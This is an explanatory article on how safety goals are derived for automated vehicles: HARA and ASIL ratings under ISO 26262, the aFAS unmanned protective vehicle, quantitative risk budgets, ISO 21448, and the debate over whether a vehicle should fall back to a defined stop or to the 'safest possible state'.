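# Safety Goals for Automated Vehicles and the Safest Possible State

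## Hazards, operating situations and what automation changes

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate, brake and respond to traffic by itself. Engineers call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task the automated driving system, or ADS. The ADS sometimes fails, so its designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle must achieve when it does. They write these decisions as safety goals, which are top-level requirements on the vehicle that keep the risk from one or more hazards acceptable. For example, a safety goal for an ordinary car might be that it never brakes hard without cause.

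In an ordinary car, a safety goal can rely on the driver to steer to the roadside if something breaks. When nobody is ready to drive, the goal also has to specify where the vehicle should go, and the best place depends on the road, the traffic and the fault. In *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2018) proposed, in general terms, that the vehicle should always be able to reach a "safest possible state", given the hazards present and its circumstances. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether this is the right goal and whether anyone can build a car that meets it.

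Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Car engineers were already using the phrase "unreasonable risk", and explaining it requires defining a few other terms first.

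### Hazard, situation, risk and fallback

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, counts only injury to people and damage to their health as harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) points out that this definition excludes damage to the car itself. Gleirscher and Kugele also include damage and loss. The difference seldom matters much for a car at speed, since most of the hazards involved can kill people.

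A broken sensor that endangers nobody in a parked car may be deadly when the car is travelling at speed with a queue of traffic around the bend. Engineers therefore study a fault together with an operational situation, meaning the circumstances in which the hazard arises. Gleirscher and Kugele describe a situation by facts about the vehicle, the driver and the road. In their worked example, a car takes an exit in a tunnel at between 30 and 90 km/h, the driver is properly seated, and there is a crossing on the next stretch of road.

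The operational design domain (ODD) is much wider than an operational situation. It is the full set of conditions for which a developer designed the system. According to *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021), it can restrict the surroundings, the geography and the time of day, and it can require the presence or absence of certain road or traffic features. A developer might choose motorways in dry weather, below 100 km/h. The developer fixes the ODD before the car goes on the road, whereas operational situations arise one at a time during driving and are too varied to list in full. Schildbach warns that for automated vehicles the number of requirements "explodes" and may even become infinite, and suggests restricting the vehicle to well-defined environments as a partial remedy.

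Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Comparing a manoeuvre that has a fair chance of bruising a passenger with one that has a tiny chance of killing several people therefore requires a common scale. ISO 26262 requires the absence of unreasonable risk rather than zero risk, which is unachievable. It defines a risk as unreasonable when people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Someone has to choose that threshold, because it cannot be derived from measurements of the vehicle.

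A safe state is a state without unreasonable risk, though the standards differ on the details. Under this definition, a slowly moving car could be in a safe state, and a car could still be at unreasonable risk after it has stopped.

Fallback is what the ADS or a person does when the ADS cannot go on driving normally. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ISO and SAE International wrote together, gives the standard account. Most people in the field call it J3016, after SAE's technically equivalent document. J3016 gives two triggers for fallback, a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably and an exit from the ODD. An exit can happen with every component working, for instance when snow starts to fall on a car designed for dry roads. Fallback often ends in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped condition that reduces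 the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

### Who must act when the system fails

J3016 is best known for its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For safety goals, it is more useful to distinguish the levels by who must act when the system fails than by how capable the system is.

| Level | Who drives while the system works | Who must act when it fails |
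|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road throughout | The driver, at once |
| 3, conditional automation | The ADS, within its ODD | A person who stands ready, usually after a request and some seconds of warning |
| 4, high automation | The ADS, within its ODD | The ADS |
| 5, full automation | The ADS, wherever a human driver could manage | The ADS |

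The automation levels describe the roles that the system's design assigns. A driver who reads a newspaper while a level 2 system steers is still the driver and still has to catch the system's failures.

At levels 1 and 2, control can return to the driver abruptly. In an example from J3016, a camera failure prevents a level 1 steering aid from detecting lane markings reliably. The system displays a message and disengages at the same moment, and the driver must resume steering immediately.

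At Level 3, some time passes between a failure and the human response. If a radar sensor fails, the ADS asks the person on standby to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. Some failures trigger no request, and when a tyre bursts, J3016 relies on the person to feel the car handling badly and step in. Koopman (2021), in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles*, thinks this is risky because someone whom the manufacturer has told not to watch the road may be absorbed in a film or video game. A rule of the time for automated driving in slow traffic jams allowed ten seconds for a takeover, which Koopman considers too short for complex situations at higher speeds. A car at 80 km/h covers about 220 metres in that time.

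If the person does not respond, a level 3 vehicle may brake to a stop in its path. J3016 classifies this as a failure mitigation strategy, separate from fallback. Some level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder. They are still not level 4, because a level 4 system has to manage this whenever the need arises within its ODD. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), describes level 4 as a developer's promise that the system will reliably reach an acceptable stop by itself. Developers make no such promise for level 3, which is why the human has to be there.

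In J3016's example of level 4, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks, and summons help. It may do this in limp-home mode, with limited speed or steering, and may temporarily leave its ODD. A level 5 vehicle must also handle such failures itself, but its operation isn't restricted to an ODD.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), level 2 systems are available in privately owned cars, and level 3 systems have been available in select models since 2021. Level 4 operates in limited deployments, such as the taxi services in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta, and no level 5 vehicles are for sale.

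### Why switching off no longer works

Traditionally, when a driver assistance system detects a fault, it switches itself off and leaves the car to the driver. Engineers call such a system fail-silent, or more loosely fail-safe. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020), a report on verifying a vehicle control system, states that a level 2 system need only shut down the assistance function safely when an error occurs.

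Shutting down after a fault was a reasonable design for a lane-keeping aid. The aid assists a person who is already driving, so turning it off leaves an ordinary car with an ordinary driver, a risk that society accepted long ago. Shutting down also protects against the greater danger of a faulty computer continuing to steer. The designers did not need to work out where the car should go next, because the driver would decide that.

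The argument depends on an attentive driver, which is doubtful even at level 2. Koopman notes that people supervise automation badly, and get worse at it as the automation improves. Experiments have tested the hardest case, silent failure, in which the system goes wrong without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) describes an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which lane-keeping failed silently, and drivers busy with other tasks responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after silent failures than when driving by hand. These experiments show that a person in the driver's seat can be a poor backup, but they don't measure how well people take over after a clear alarm, so the results can't be generalized to all handovers.

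The argument fails completely when nobody is ready to drive. If an ADS switches itself off at 80 km/h in an empty car, a vehicle weighing a tonne or two keeps moving with no one steering it. Schildbach finds a "tacit assumption" in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 that a vehicle reaches a safe state once the faulty function is off. Schildbach expected the second edition to address this problem by treating availability, a system's capacity to keep working, as a safety property of its own.

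The ADS needs to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault. Often it only has to work at reduced performance, which is called fail-degraded, and only for long enough to finish the fallback. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* describes keeping the system working for a limited time, for example until the vehicle triggers a safety brake. The redundancy this requires adds expense and weight. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists redundant steering, brakes, sensors and control algorithms.

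Redundancy buys the vehicle some seconds or minutes of further driving. It leaves open how the vehicle should spend them.

### A sensor fails in a tunnel

One example will help to compare the answers. A level 4 car is travelling at 80 km/h through a tunnel when it loses a forward sensor. The steering, brakes and other sensors still work, but the system now detects obstacles ahead less reliably and at shorter range. The tunnel has no hard shoulder. There is an exit 600 metres ahead, about 27 seconds away at the current speed. Nobody on board is ready to drive.

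This case resembles Gleirscher and Kugele's tunnel-exit scenario, except that their car has a driver. Two of the three responses they model for the sensor fault return control to that driver, so neither is available here.

Existing guidance supports different responses. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility, contrasts two vehicles. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might halt immediately. The car in the tunnel has a fault like the shuttle's, but it is travelling at the highway car's speed and has no shoulder to use. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a 2026 proposal for guidance on the UN rules. The proposal lists stopping in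 the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states, but does not prescribe which to choose.

The car has four main options, each with a danger of its own.

- It can stop in its lane. Moderate braking would bring it to rest in under six seconds and little more than 60 metres. The danger is then from behind, since a following driver may not expect a stationary car in a tunnel. Koopman regards stops in the lane as tolerable mainly in slow traffic, where the other vehicles are slow as well.
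- It can slow down and continue to the exit. At 40 km/h the trip takes 54 seconds, and throughout that time the car may run into something that the lost sensor would have detected, such as the tail of a queue.
- It can continue normally, on the strength of its remaining sensors. A second fault could then be fatal. In Gleirscher and Kugele's example it is the combination of a sensor fault and a software fault in the lane-keeping aid that can end in a high-speed collision.
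- It can ask a remote operator, a person outside the vehicle who can assess it, approve manoeuvres or arrange its recovery. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance, in which the person advises the vehicle on where to go, from remote driving, in which the person takes over the whole task. Either needs a connection, which a tunnel may block, and the car travels another 22 metres for every second it waits at full speed.

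Some of these options can be combined. The car could slow down while it waits for the operator, or head for the exit and stop short if its remaining sensors detect something. A passenger's medical emergency or a lorry close behind might change the ranking again.

Views differ on what a safety goal should require of this car. One is that it should come to a type of stop its designers defined in advance. Another is that it should reach the safest state still available to it. A third is that it may enter any state, moving or stationary, whose risk is below an accepted level. The disagreement is about whether a vehicle can find and reach such a state in time, whether a stopped vehicle is safe, and who is responsible for the remaining risk.

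## How safety goals are derived from hazards

The car industry's standard method for writing safety goals is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). ISO 26262 requires it early in development, before engineers settle the hardware and software. Each goal from a HARA has a rating, an intended safe state and a time limit, and for the tunnel car the safe state is the one that is hard to define.

### From a function to a safety goal

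*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (Varadarajan, Oosthoek and colleagues, 2016) works through the procedure for an ordinary cruise control. It begins with an item definition, which describes the system, its functions and its connections to the rest of the car. This cruise control holds a set speed and never applies the brakes, so the driver has to brake for slower traffic. One of its functions is to deliver the requested power to the wheels.

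Engineers then use guide words such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "unintended activation" to work out how each function could go wrong. For engine power, "more than intended" describes a malfunction in which the wheels receive too much power, and the resulting hazard is unintended acceleration.

A hazardous event is a hazard combined with a particular operational situation. For example, unintended acceleration on an empty road and unintended acceleration towards a queue of traffic are separate hazardous events. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) describes the scales as follows:

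| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E) | E0, extremely unlikely | E4, highly probable |
| Controllability (C) | C0, easy to control | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. The fault rate is unknown at this stage because the system has not been designed yet.

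The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). The standard gives the result in a table, but adding the class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower total, or any class of zero, is QM ("quality management"), which means the industry's normal quality practices are enough.

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal. Engineers merge similar goals, and according to *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), the merged goal takes the highest ASIL among them. One goal for the cruise control is that the system should not cause unintended acceleration by sending excess power to the wheels. Varadarajan and colleagues rated this goal ASIL C.

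They also gave it a safe state, "disengaged", in which the system releases the throttle to the driver. Their other two goals, on unintended deceleration and sudden loss of power, have the same safe state. The last entry is the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event. The system has to detect the fault and respond within that time.

### One rating, with and without a driver

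In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all about cars that produce unintended drive force. In one case, a car travelling at 40 km/h is slowing as it approaches an urban junction, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing its lane 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the event S3 because the collision could be fatal, and E4 because cars meet this situation very often.

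The hazard has a controllability rating of C1. At 40 km/h, the car takes three seconds to cover 33 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 24 metres, provided the brakes can overpower the motor. The ratings for severity (S3), exposure (E4) and controllability (C1) add up to 8, which corresponds to ASIL B.

Without a driver, only the person in the road can react, and that person has less than three seconds to notice that the car isn't stopping. Engineers who don't want to depend on that reaction would choose C3, which makes the total 10, or ASIL D, for the same car, speed and fault.

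Controllability under ISO 26262 covers only the reactions of drivers and other road users, so an ADS's ability to brake by itself doesn't count towards it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first level 3 system. Automatic braking is a safety measure, which the safety goal requires after the rating. The time interval here would be three seconds at most, and less if the fault makes the car accelerate.

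With nobody to take over the throttle, "disengaged" is no longer available as a safe state either.

### The unmanned protective vehicle

Lorries crashing into the protective vehicles behind roadworks are a major cause of death among road workers in Germany. The German project aFAS set out to build a driverless protective vehicle that follows a working vehicle along the motorway hard shoulder at 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published the vehicle's complete HARA in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, although companies normally keep theirs confidential.

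The vehicle has three automated modes. In Follow Mode, it stays about 90 metres behind the leading vehicle and uses the lane markings to stay on the shoulder. In Coupled Mode, it closes the gap to about 10 metres and copies the leading vehicle's motion so it can pass the lanes where traffic joins and leaves the motorway. In Safe Halt, it brakes to a standstill and stays there.

The team worked in six steps: they listed functions, then malfunctions, then hazards, combined the hazards with operating scenarios, rated the results, and wrote safety goals. They repeated these steps many times, sometimes to change what the vehicle was supposed to do. For example, they dropped a plan to let it drive around obstacles by entering the right-hand lane, because this was too difficult for the project's resources. At other times they kept the function and divided a hazard more finely, so that the resulting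 goals were easier to implement.

Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) report 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*. The obvious danger was that the vehicle would steer off the shoulder into fast traffic. An early goal was that the vehicle must not cross the shoulder markings. This goal was rated ASIL D, so every part involved in meeting it, including the cameras and other sensors, had to satisfy the strictest requirements in the standard.

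The team separated two versions of the hazard. With full steering lock, the vehicle would cut quickly across the motorway, and other drivers could hardly avoid it (S3, E4, C3, so ASIL D). With a small steering angle, it would drift into the next lane at perhaps 0.4 metres per second, and car drivers could easily brake or go around it (S3, E4, C1, so ASIL B).

Nolte and colleagues therefore wrote a new goal that limits the steering angle to 3 degrees, which is enough for the wide bends of a motorway. The new goal took over the ASIL D rating, and the goal about shoulder markings dropped to ASIL B. This made the vehicle much easier to build, because a steering limit is simple and needs no understanding of the surroundings, whereas detecting lane markings reliably is hard.

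Another goal requires the vehicle to switch to Safe Halt when it leaves its tolerance ranges, for example when it strays too far sideways from the leading vehicle's path. This goal is rated only QM because the team judged that other drivers could cope with a slow vehicle that protrudes into their lane with its warning device on. But a separate goal, that intended mode changes must happen, is rated ASIL B, because a vehicle that fails to switch to Safe Halt carries on outside its design limits and may drift into traffic.

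Safe Halt could serve as the single safe state because the task was narrow. Nolte and colleagues write that stopping was acceptable in every scenario because the speed was low and the area restricted, and they call this "an enabling factor of the project". The HARA lists an unintended stop in Follow Mode on the hard shoulder as no hazard. A passenger car that stops from 80 km/h in a tunnel lane has neither the low speed nor the restricted area.

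The single safe state in Coupled Mode depends on a judgement about other drivers. The vehicle may stop in a lane where cars are joining or leaving the motorway. The team considered a rear-end collision with severe injuries possible (S2) and the situation routine (E4), but rated it controllable (C0) because drivers leaving the motorway are already braking and those joining it are still fairly slow. A rating of C1 would have brought the sum of the three ratings to 7, and stopping there would have needed a safety goal with ASIL A.

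The ratings are mostly expert opinion. The project investigated a few exposure figures, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the shoulder, but the experts rated severity and controllability entirely on their own judgment. Their experience ranged from one year to more than ten. Stolte and colleagues found it challenging to cover everything even for this small task, and expected broader systems to need better methods.

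Other teams have used HARA for similarly confined vehicles. In *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues split driverless valet parking into a manageable number of scenarios and derived nine safety goals. One of the two ASIL D goals is that the function must not activate outside the controlled parking area. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies the protective vehicle's procedure to a vehicle depot and identifies eight hazards. Its ratings distinguish speeds below 10 mph from speeds of 10 to 25 mph, and restricted areas from those where pedestrians can walk freely. In both projects, engineers could limit the situations they had to analyze because somebody controlled the site.

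### Why a list of situations may never be complete

A HARA only makes a car safe if its list of hazardous events is complete. If the engineers miss an event, no safety goal covers it, and even flawless later work won't make up for the omission. ISO 26262 therefore calls for an explicit argument that the goals are complete.

Experts can test whether the list is complete by challenging each scenario. Stolte and colleagues cite Johansson's suggestion that the list is probably complete once the experts find no further scenarios that lead to new goals. This is reasonable for a vehicle that drives slowly along a hard shoulder, but with a car that drives all over a city, the experts may run out of ideas before they have found every goal.

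Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that there is a more fundamental problem than the length of the list. An ADS chooses how to drive, and these choices change which situations it meets.

One example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. In an ordinary car this is plainly a hazard, since the driver expects the brakes to be stronger. Engineers can use traffic statistics to estimate how often drivers need to brake harder than that, and the fault does not change how often they need to. An ADS that detects the fault can slow down and leave larger gaps. If its developers have also programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will seldom need more than 4 m/s².

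This makes the analysis circular. Engineers need the exposure rating to write the goal, they need the goal to design the driving behaviour, and the driving behaviour affects the exposure. For example, the tunnel car will encounter fewer tunnels without a hard shoulder if its route planner avoids tunnels.

Exposure measured with human drivers may not apply to an ADS. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), where SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", discusses a case study in which de Gelder and colleagues estimated exposure from trips by experienced drivers on a prescribed route. An ADS on the same route might keep different distances and so meet different situations.

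Warg and colleagues also object that a HARA fixes one exposure rating for the whole life of the car. Exposure to snow or pedestrians varies with the season and the street, and an ADS could look up local conditions as it drives. They add that a HARA treats a loss of braking power as a hazard in itself, even though the danger depends on how the ADS responds.

### Budgets for accidents

Warg and colleagues propose defining safety goals in terms of accidents instead of situations. Their method, the quantitative risk norm, sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries or deaths. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types and assign each type a share of the allowed frequency. Each type becomes one safety goal.

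Let f(j,k) be the frequency with which incidents of type k cause consequences of class j, and let F(j) be the limit for that class. For every class j, the sum of f(j,k) over all incident types must be lower than F(j).

An example budget has two incident types, collisions with pedestrians or cyclists at under 10 km/h and those at 10 to 70 km/h. Warg and colleagues assume, only for illustration, that 70% of the slower collisions cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The other figures below are also invented and are included only to show the arithmetic.

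| Events per million hours | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the norm | 8 | 3 | 0.3 |
| From 10 slow collisions | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| From 1 faster collision | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 |

The total for moderate injuries exceeds the budget. If the engineers reduce the allowance for slow collisions from 10 to 8 per million hours, the total falls to 2.9, which is within the budget. The safety goal is then to keep collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds under 10 km/h to fewer than eight per million hours. The designers have to find a way to meet it.

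Such a list of goals can be complete by construction. Every collision involves some object at some speed, so a classification that covers all objects and speeds covers every collision. Warg and colleagues also include near misses, and incidents that the car causes among other road users.

These goals don't specify a situation, a time interval or a safe state. The tunnel car could stop in its lane or drive slowly to the exit, as long as collisions across all such cars stay within budget, including those where another car hits one from behind. Designers can therefore choose a different response for each road, but the goals don't specify which one to choose.

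*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows how a budget can limit a car's speed. It uses a norm for impacts with pedestrians, informed by Swedish accident data, that becomes ten times stricter with each step in impact speed.

| Impact speed | Minimum average time between impacts |
|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
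| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

In one example, a car on urban roads with a 70 km/h limit has a dangerous encounter with a pedestrian once every 10,000 hours. Simulation might show that a car travelling at 60 km/h has a 5% chance of hitting the pedestrian at 10 to 20 km/h. Dividing 10,000 hours by 0.05 gives one such impact every 200,000 hours, which is five times the acceptable rate of one every 1,000,000 hours. The car has to drive more slowly on these roads, or its developers have to reduce the chance of an impact to 1%. The calculation includes the car's behaviour, so the circularity in HARA does not arise in the same way.

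Such goals are hard to prove by driving, since a thousand cars running day and night would need about 114 years to cover a billion hours. Werling and colleagues show how redundancy can reduce the testing needed. Suppose that three sensors of different kinds miss zero, one and two pedestrians in 1,000 encounters, and that the car brakes when at least two of them detect someone. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Testing only the whole car, without measuring each sensor separately, would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as much data. But the saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and thick fog could cause more than one to fail at once.

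Warg and colleagues acknowledge that the norm amounts to saying how many people a car may kill or injure per hour of operation. They add that a budget could satisfy every limit and still be unacceptable, for example if nearly all the permitted deaths were children because children are harder to detect. They leave it to society and politics to set the limits.

ISO 26262 involves the same kind of choice but leaves it implicit. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard states neither the risk acceptance criteria behind the ASILs nor the amount of risk reduction that each one requires. Someone decided that S3, E4 and C3 together should lead to ASIL D, but the table doesn't show what death rate they had in mind.

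The list of incident types is complete, but engineers still have to study scenarios and failures to show that their design keeps each type within its budget. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity moves to the design stage. This is still an improvement on a HARA, in which missing a scenario means missing a safety goal. If engineers miss a scenario at the design stage, the goal remains in place, and they can later discover from accident records that the car is not meeting it.

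### How defenders of the standard reply

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes revising the ratings instead of replacing them. It keeps severity, exposure and controllability but broadens controllability into two elements. Transferability, the system's ability to fall back safely, replaces the driver's reaction. Predictability is how well other people can anticipate what the vehicle will do.

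Predictability seems a useful addition, since the protective vehicle's ratings already depended on what other drivers would do. Transferability is more doubtful, because if engineers take a good fallback into account when they rate a hazard, they lower the ASIL of the goal that requires the fallback. They would need to rate failures of the fallback separately, as the aFAS team did with the change to Safe Halt.

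At BMW, Werling and colleagues offer a more practical answer, because they used both numbers and ASILs and obtained regulatory approval. Their system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They say they know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazards. They shorten the list by considering only the circumstances that affect the consequences of a bad manoeuvre, and leave its causes for later. For example, rain makes the car more likely to brake too late, but in their analysis it does not change the collision's consequences, so they leave it out at this stage.

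In one example with illustrative numbers, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. This happens about once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. If the automated car did not react, it would always crash, and one crash in ten would be fatal. The unmitigated risk is therefore 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour. The target for this scenario is at most one death per billion hours, so the car may fail to react in at most one encounter out of two million.

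For compliance, they also rate the event under ISO 26262. The classes are E2, C3 and S3, which add up to 8 and so give ASIL B. This is the second-lowest level, yet the numerical target is strict enough to require redundant sensors, so an ASIL does not measure the same thing as a failure probability.

They keep ASILs because of software. A faulty line of code does not wear out at random like a brake pipe, and there is no broadly accepted statistical method for showing how reliable software is. Engineers instead rely on design reviews, coding rules and tests that have worked on past projects, and the ASIL determines how strict these must be. Warg and colleagues accept that such evidence can still be used under a risk norm. This narrows the disagreement, since both groups want numerical limits for the whole vehicle and would keep the standard's methods for avoiding software faults.

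Defenders might also hope that language models will list more hazards than people can. In a 2024 trial by Abbaspour and colleagues, four safety engineers analysed an automatic emergency brake by hand, and four others did so with a generative AI tool. The group with the tool took 20 hours instead of 100 and found about 20% more hazards. The difference could partly reflect the people involved, since there was only one group on each side. The system was also a driver aid with a limited task.

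In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested nine language models on cases that certified engineers had already rated. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly but often left out details such as a slope or the distance to the car ahead. They rated the cases poorly. GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score, 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally. A crude set of fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

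The models were weakest at rating controllability. In the junction case above, where the experts chose C1 and ASIL B, one model chose C3 and ASIL D. Overrating an event is costly but errs on the side of caution. Underrating is more dangerous, because an event that a model wrongly rates QM may never receive a safety goal with an ASIL. The models gave a QM rating to 15% of the events that should have had an ASIL when they answered directly, and to 41% when prompted to write out their reasoning first.

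All 3,000 cases concern one kind of malfunction, and newer language models may do better. For now, these results support using models to suggest hazards and leaving the ratings to engineers. Even a model that listed hazards perfectly would not resolve the objection about exposure, because the list would still depend on how the ADS drives.

### Hazards without a fault

A car can also cause harm when nothing has broken. ISO 26262 treats the system's specification as safe and covers only departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't require the ADS to slow down for a bad road surface, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, so a HARA under ISO 26262 will not produce a safety goal for it.

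A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the standard addresses weaknesses in the function itself, foreseeable misuse by drivers, and conditions that trigger a hazard. ISO 26262 applies if the tunnel car's forward sensor breaks, while ISO 21448 applies if sunlight at the tunnel exit dazzles a working sensor.

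ISO 21448 also covers milder harm. Under ISO 26262, an event with S1 and C1 is QM however often it occurs, because even E4 brings the total to only 6. Under ISO 21448, any severity or controllability above zero is a residual risk that engineers must evaluate.

When a car has a driver, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover different hazards. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping aid that might steer too hard or too gently. No driver can control the car if the aid turns the wheel violently, so ISO 26262 requires an ASIL D mechanism, for which a simple limit on steering force is enough. A gentle drift out of the lane is usually rated QM because the driver can correct it. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer might accept one such drift per 1,000 hours, a rate that ordinary road tests can confirm.

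The protective vehicle used almost the same division, with a steering limit at ASIL D. But nobody was on board to correct a gentle drift, so the aFAS team relied on surrounding drivers to avoid the slow vehicle. The goal to stay on the shoulder therefore remained at ASIL B. Other drivers could not so easily avoid a vehicle drifting at motorway speed, so its sensors and software would have to prevent the drift almost every time, whether the cause was a broken part or a misread lane marking.

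Perception makes a strict separation awkward. An ADS might have to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. Werling and colleagues say that no current system can do this every time. Under ISO 26262, engineers should correct any error they identify, except random hardware failures, for which the standard allows a calculated rate. ISO 21448 allows for the limits of perception and suggests dividing a target for the whole vehicle among its components, but is vague about how.

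Warg and colleagues propose merging the two analyses. An emergency brake can be dangerous even when it works as specified, for instance when it brakes for a pedestrian with a heavy lorry close behind. An ADS has a broader task, to drive safely from one place to another, so they regard its intended function as safe by definition and treat every accident as a departure from it. This removes the gap between the standards, but the definition then depends on the word "safely", which means little until someone has set the limits in the risk norm. In their view, earlier proposals for cars that assess risk as they drive, including Gleirscher and Kugele's, lack a clear goal for what counts as safe.

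BMW's engineers also start with a single hazard analysis, without considering causes. Unnecessary braking counts as the same hazard whether it comes from a programming error, a flipped bit in a chip or an object the software has misidentified. They separate the causes afterwards, when they apply the methods of ISO 26262 to hardware and software faults and use statistics to estimate how often the sensors will be wrong.

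## The view that the vehicle should come to a defined stop

For a car without a driver, the obvious safe state to replace "disengaged" is a stop, as it was for the protective vehicle. Under the main standards for automated cars, fallback also ends with the vehicle stationary, in a "minimal risk condition", which it reaches through a "minimal risk manoeuvre".

### The case for a stop

A stopped car cannot drive into anything, and it needs no further decisions from the system that has just failed, only something to hold it in place. A car that keeps moving has to detect obstacles and steer correctly with damaged equipment until its journey ends. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, recommends holding the car in place by a method that works even after the car loses power.

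Designers can also guarantee in advance that a car will be able to stop. The consortium wants every automated car to be able to make a controlled stop in its path at any point of a trip, including partway through an attempt to park somewhere better. A car capable of 120 km/h would need enough reserve power to brake from that speed. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², this takes just over eight seconds and about 140 metres, so engineers can choose a backup battery that lasts long enough and test it. Sizing a battery for a goal such as "reach the safest place" would be harder, because that place might be around the corner or several kilometres away.

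A stop is also easy to check. An inspector can see whether a car has stopped, how hard it braked and whether it left its lane. To check whether a car reached the safest state available, the inspector would have to know what else it could have done and how risky each alternative was.

This matters most where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as they do in the United States. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, points out that American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable. It complains that the new UN rules compare an ADS with "a competent and careful human driver" without defining how to measure one. A requirement to stop within the lane, braking no harder than a set limit, would avoid that problem and be the same for every maker. The Alliance does not argue for such a requirement, and for collisions it would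 prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk.

All of these advantages come from stopping, not from where the vehicle stops. A track test can show that a car stops within its lane, but not whether the lane is a good place to stop.

### How the definition came to require a stop

The definition in J3016 has included the words "stable, stopped" only since the 2021 edition. The version in use in 2019, which the consortium quotes, described a condition to which a person or an ADS may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not complete a trip. The consortium noted that this version set no acceptance criteria for any particular situation.

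The British standards body made a similar change a little earlier. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists all five versions of its definition.

| Version | Main wording or change |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | A state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised" |
| June 2020 | A "stable, stopped condition", reached after fallback in order to reduce the risk of a crash |
| October 2020 | The trip cannot be "continued", where earlier versions had "completed"; a new note explains that the form of the stop depends on the ODD and the reason for it |
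| March 2022 | The risk is now of "a collision or other loss" |
| April 2023 | The vehicle gets there by a minimal risk manoeuvre; a new note includes remotely operated vehicles |

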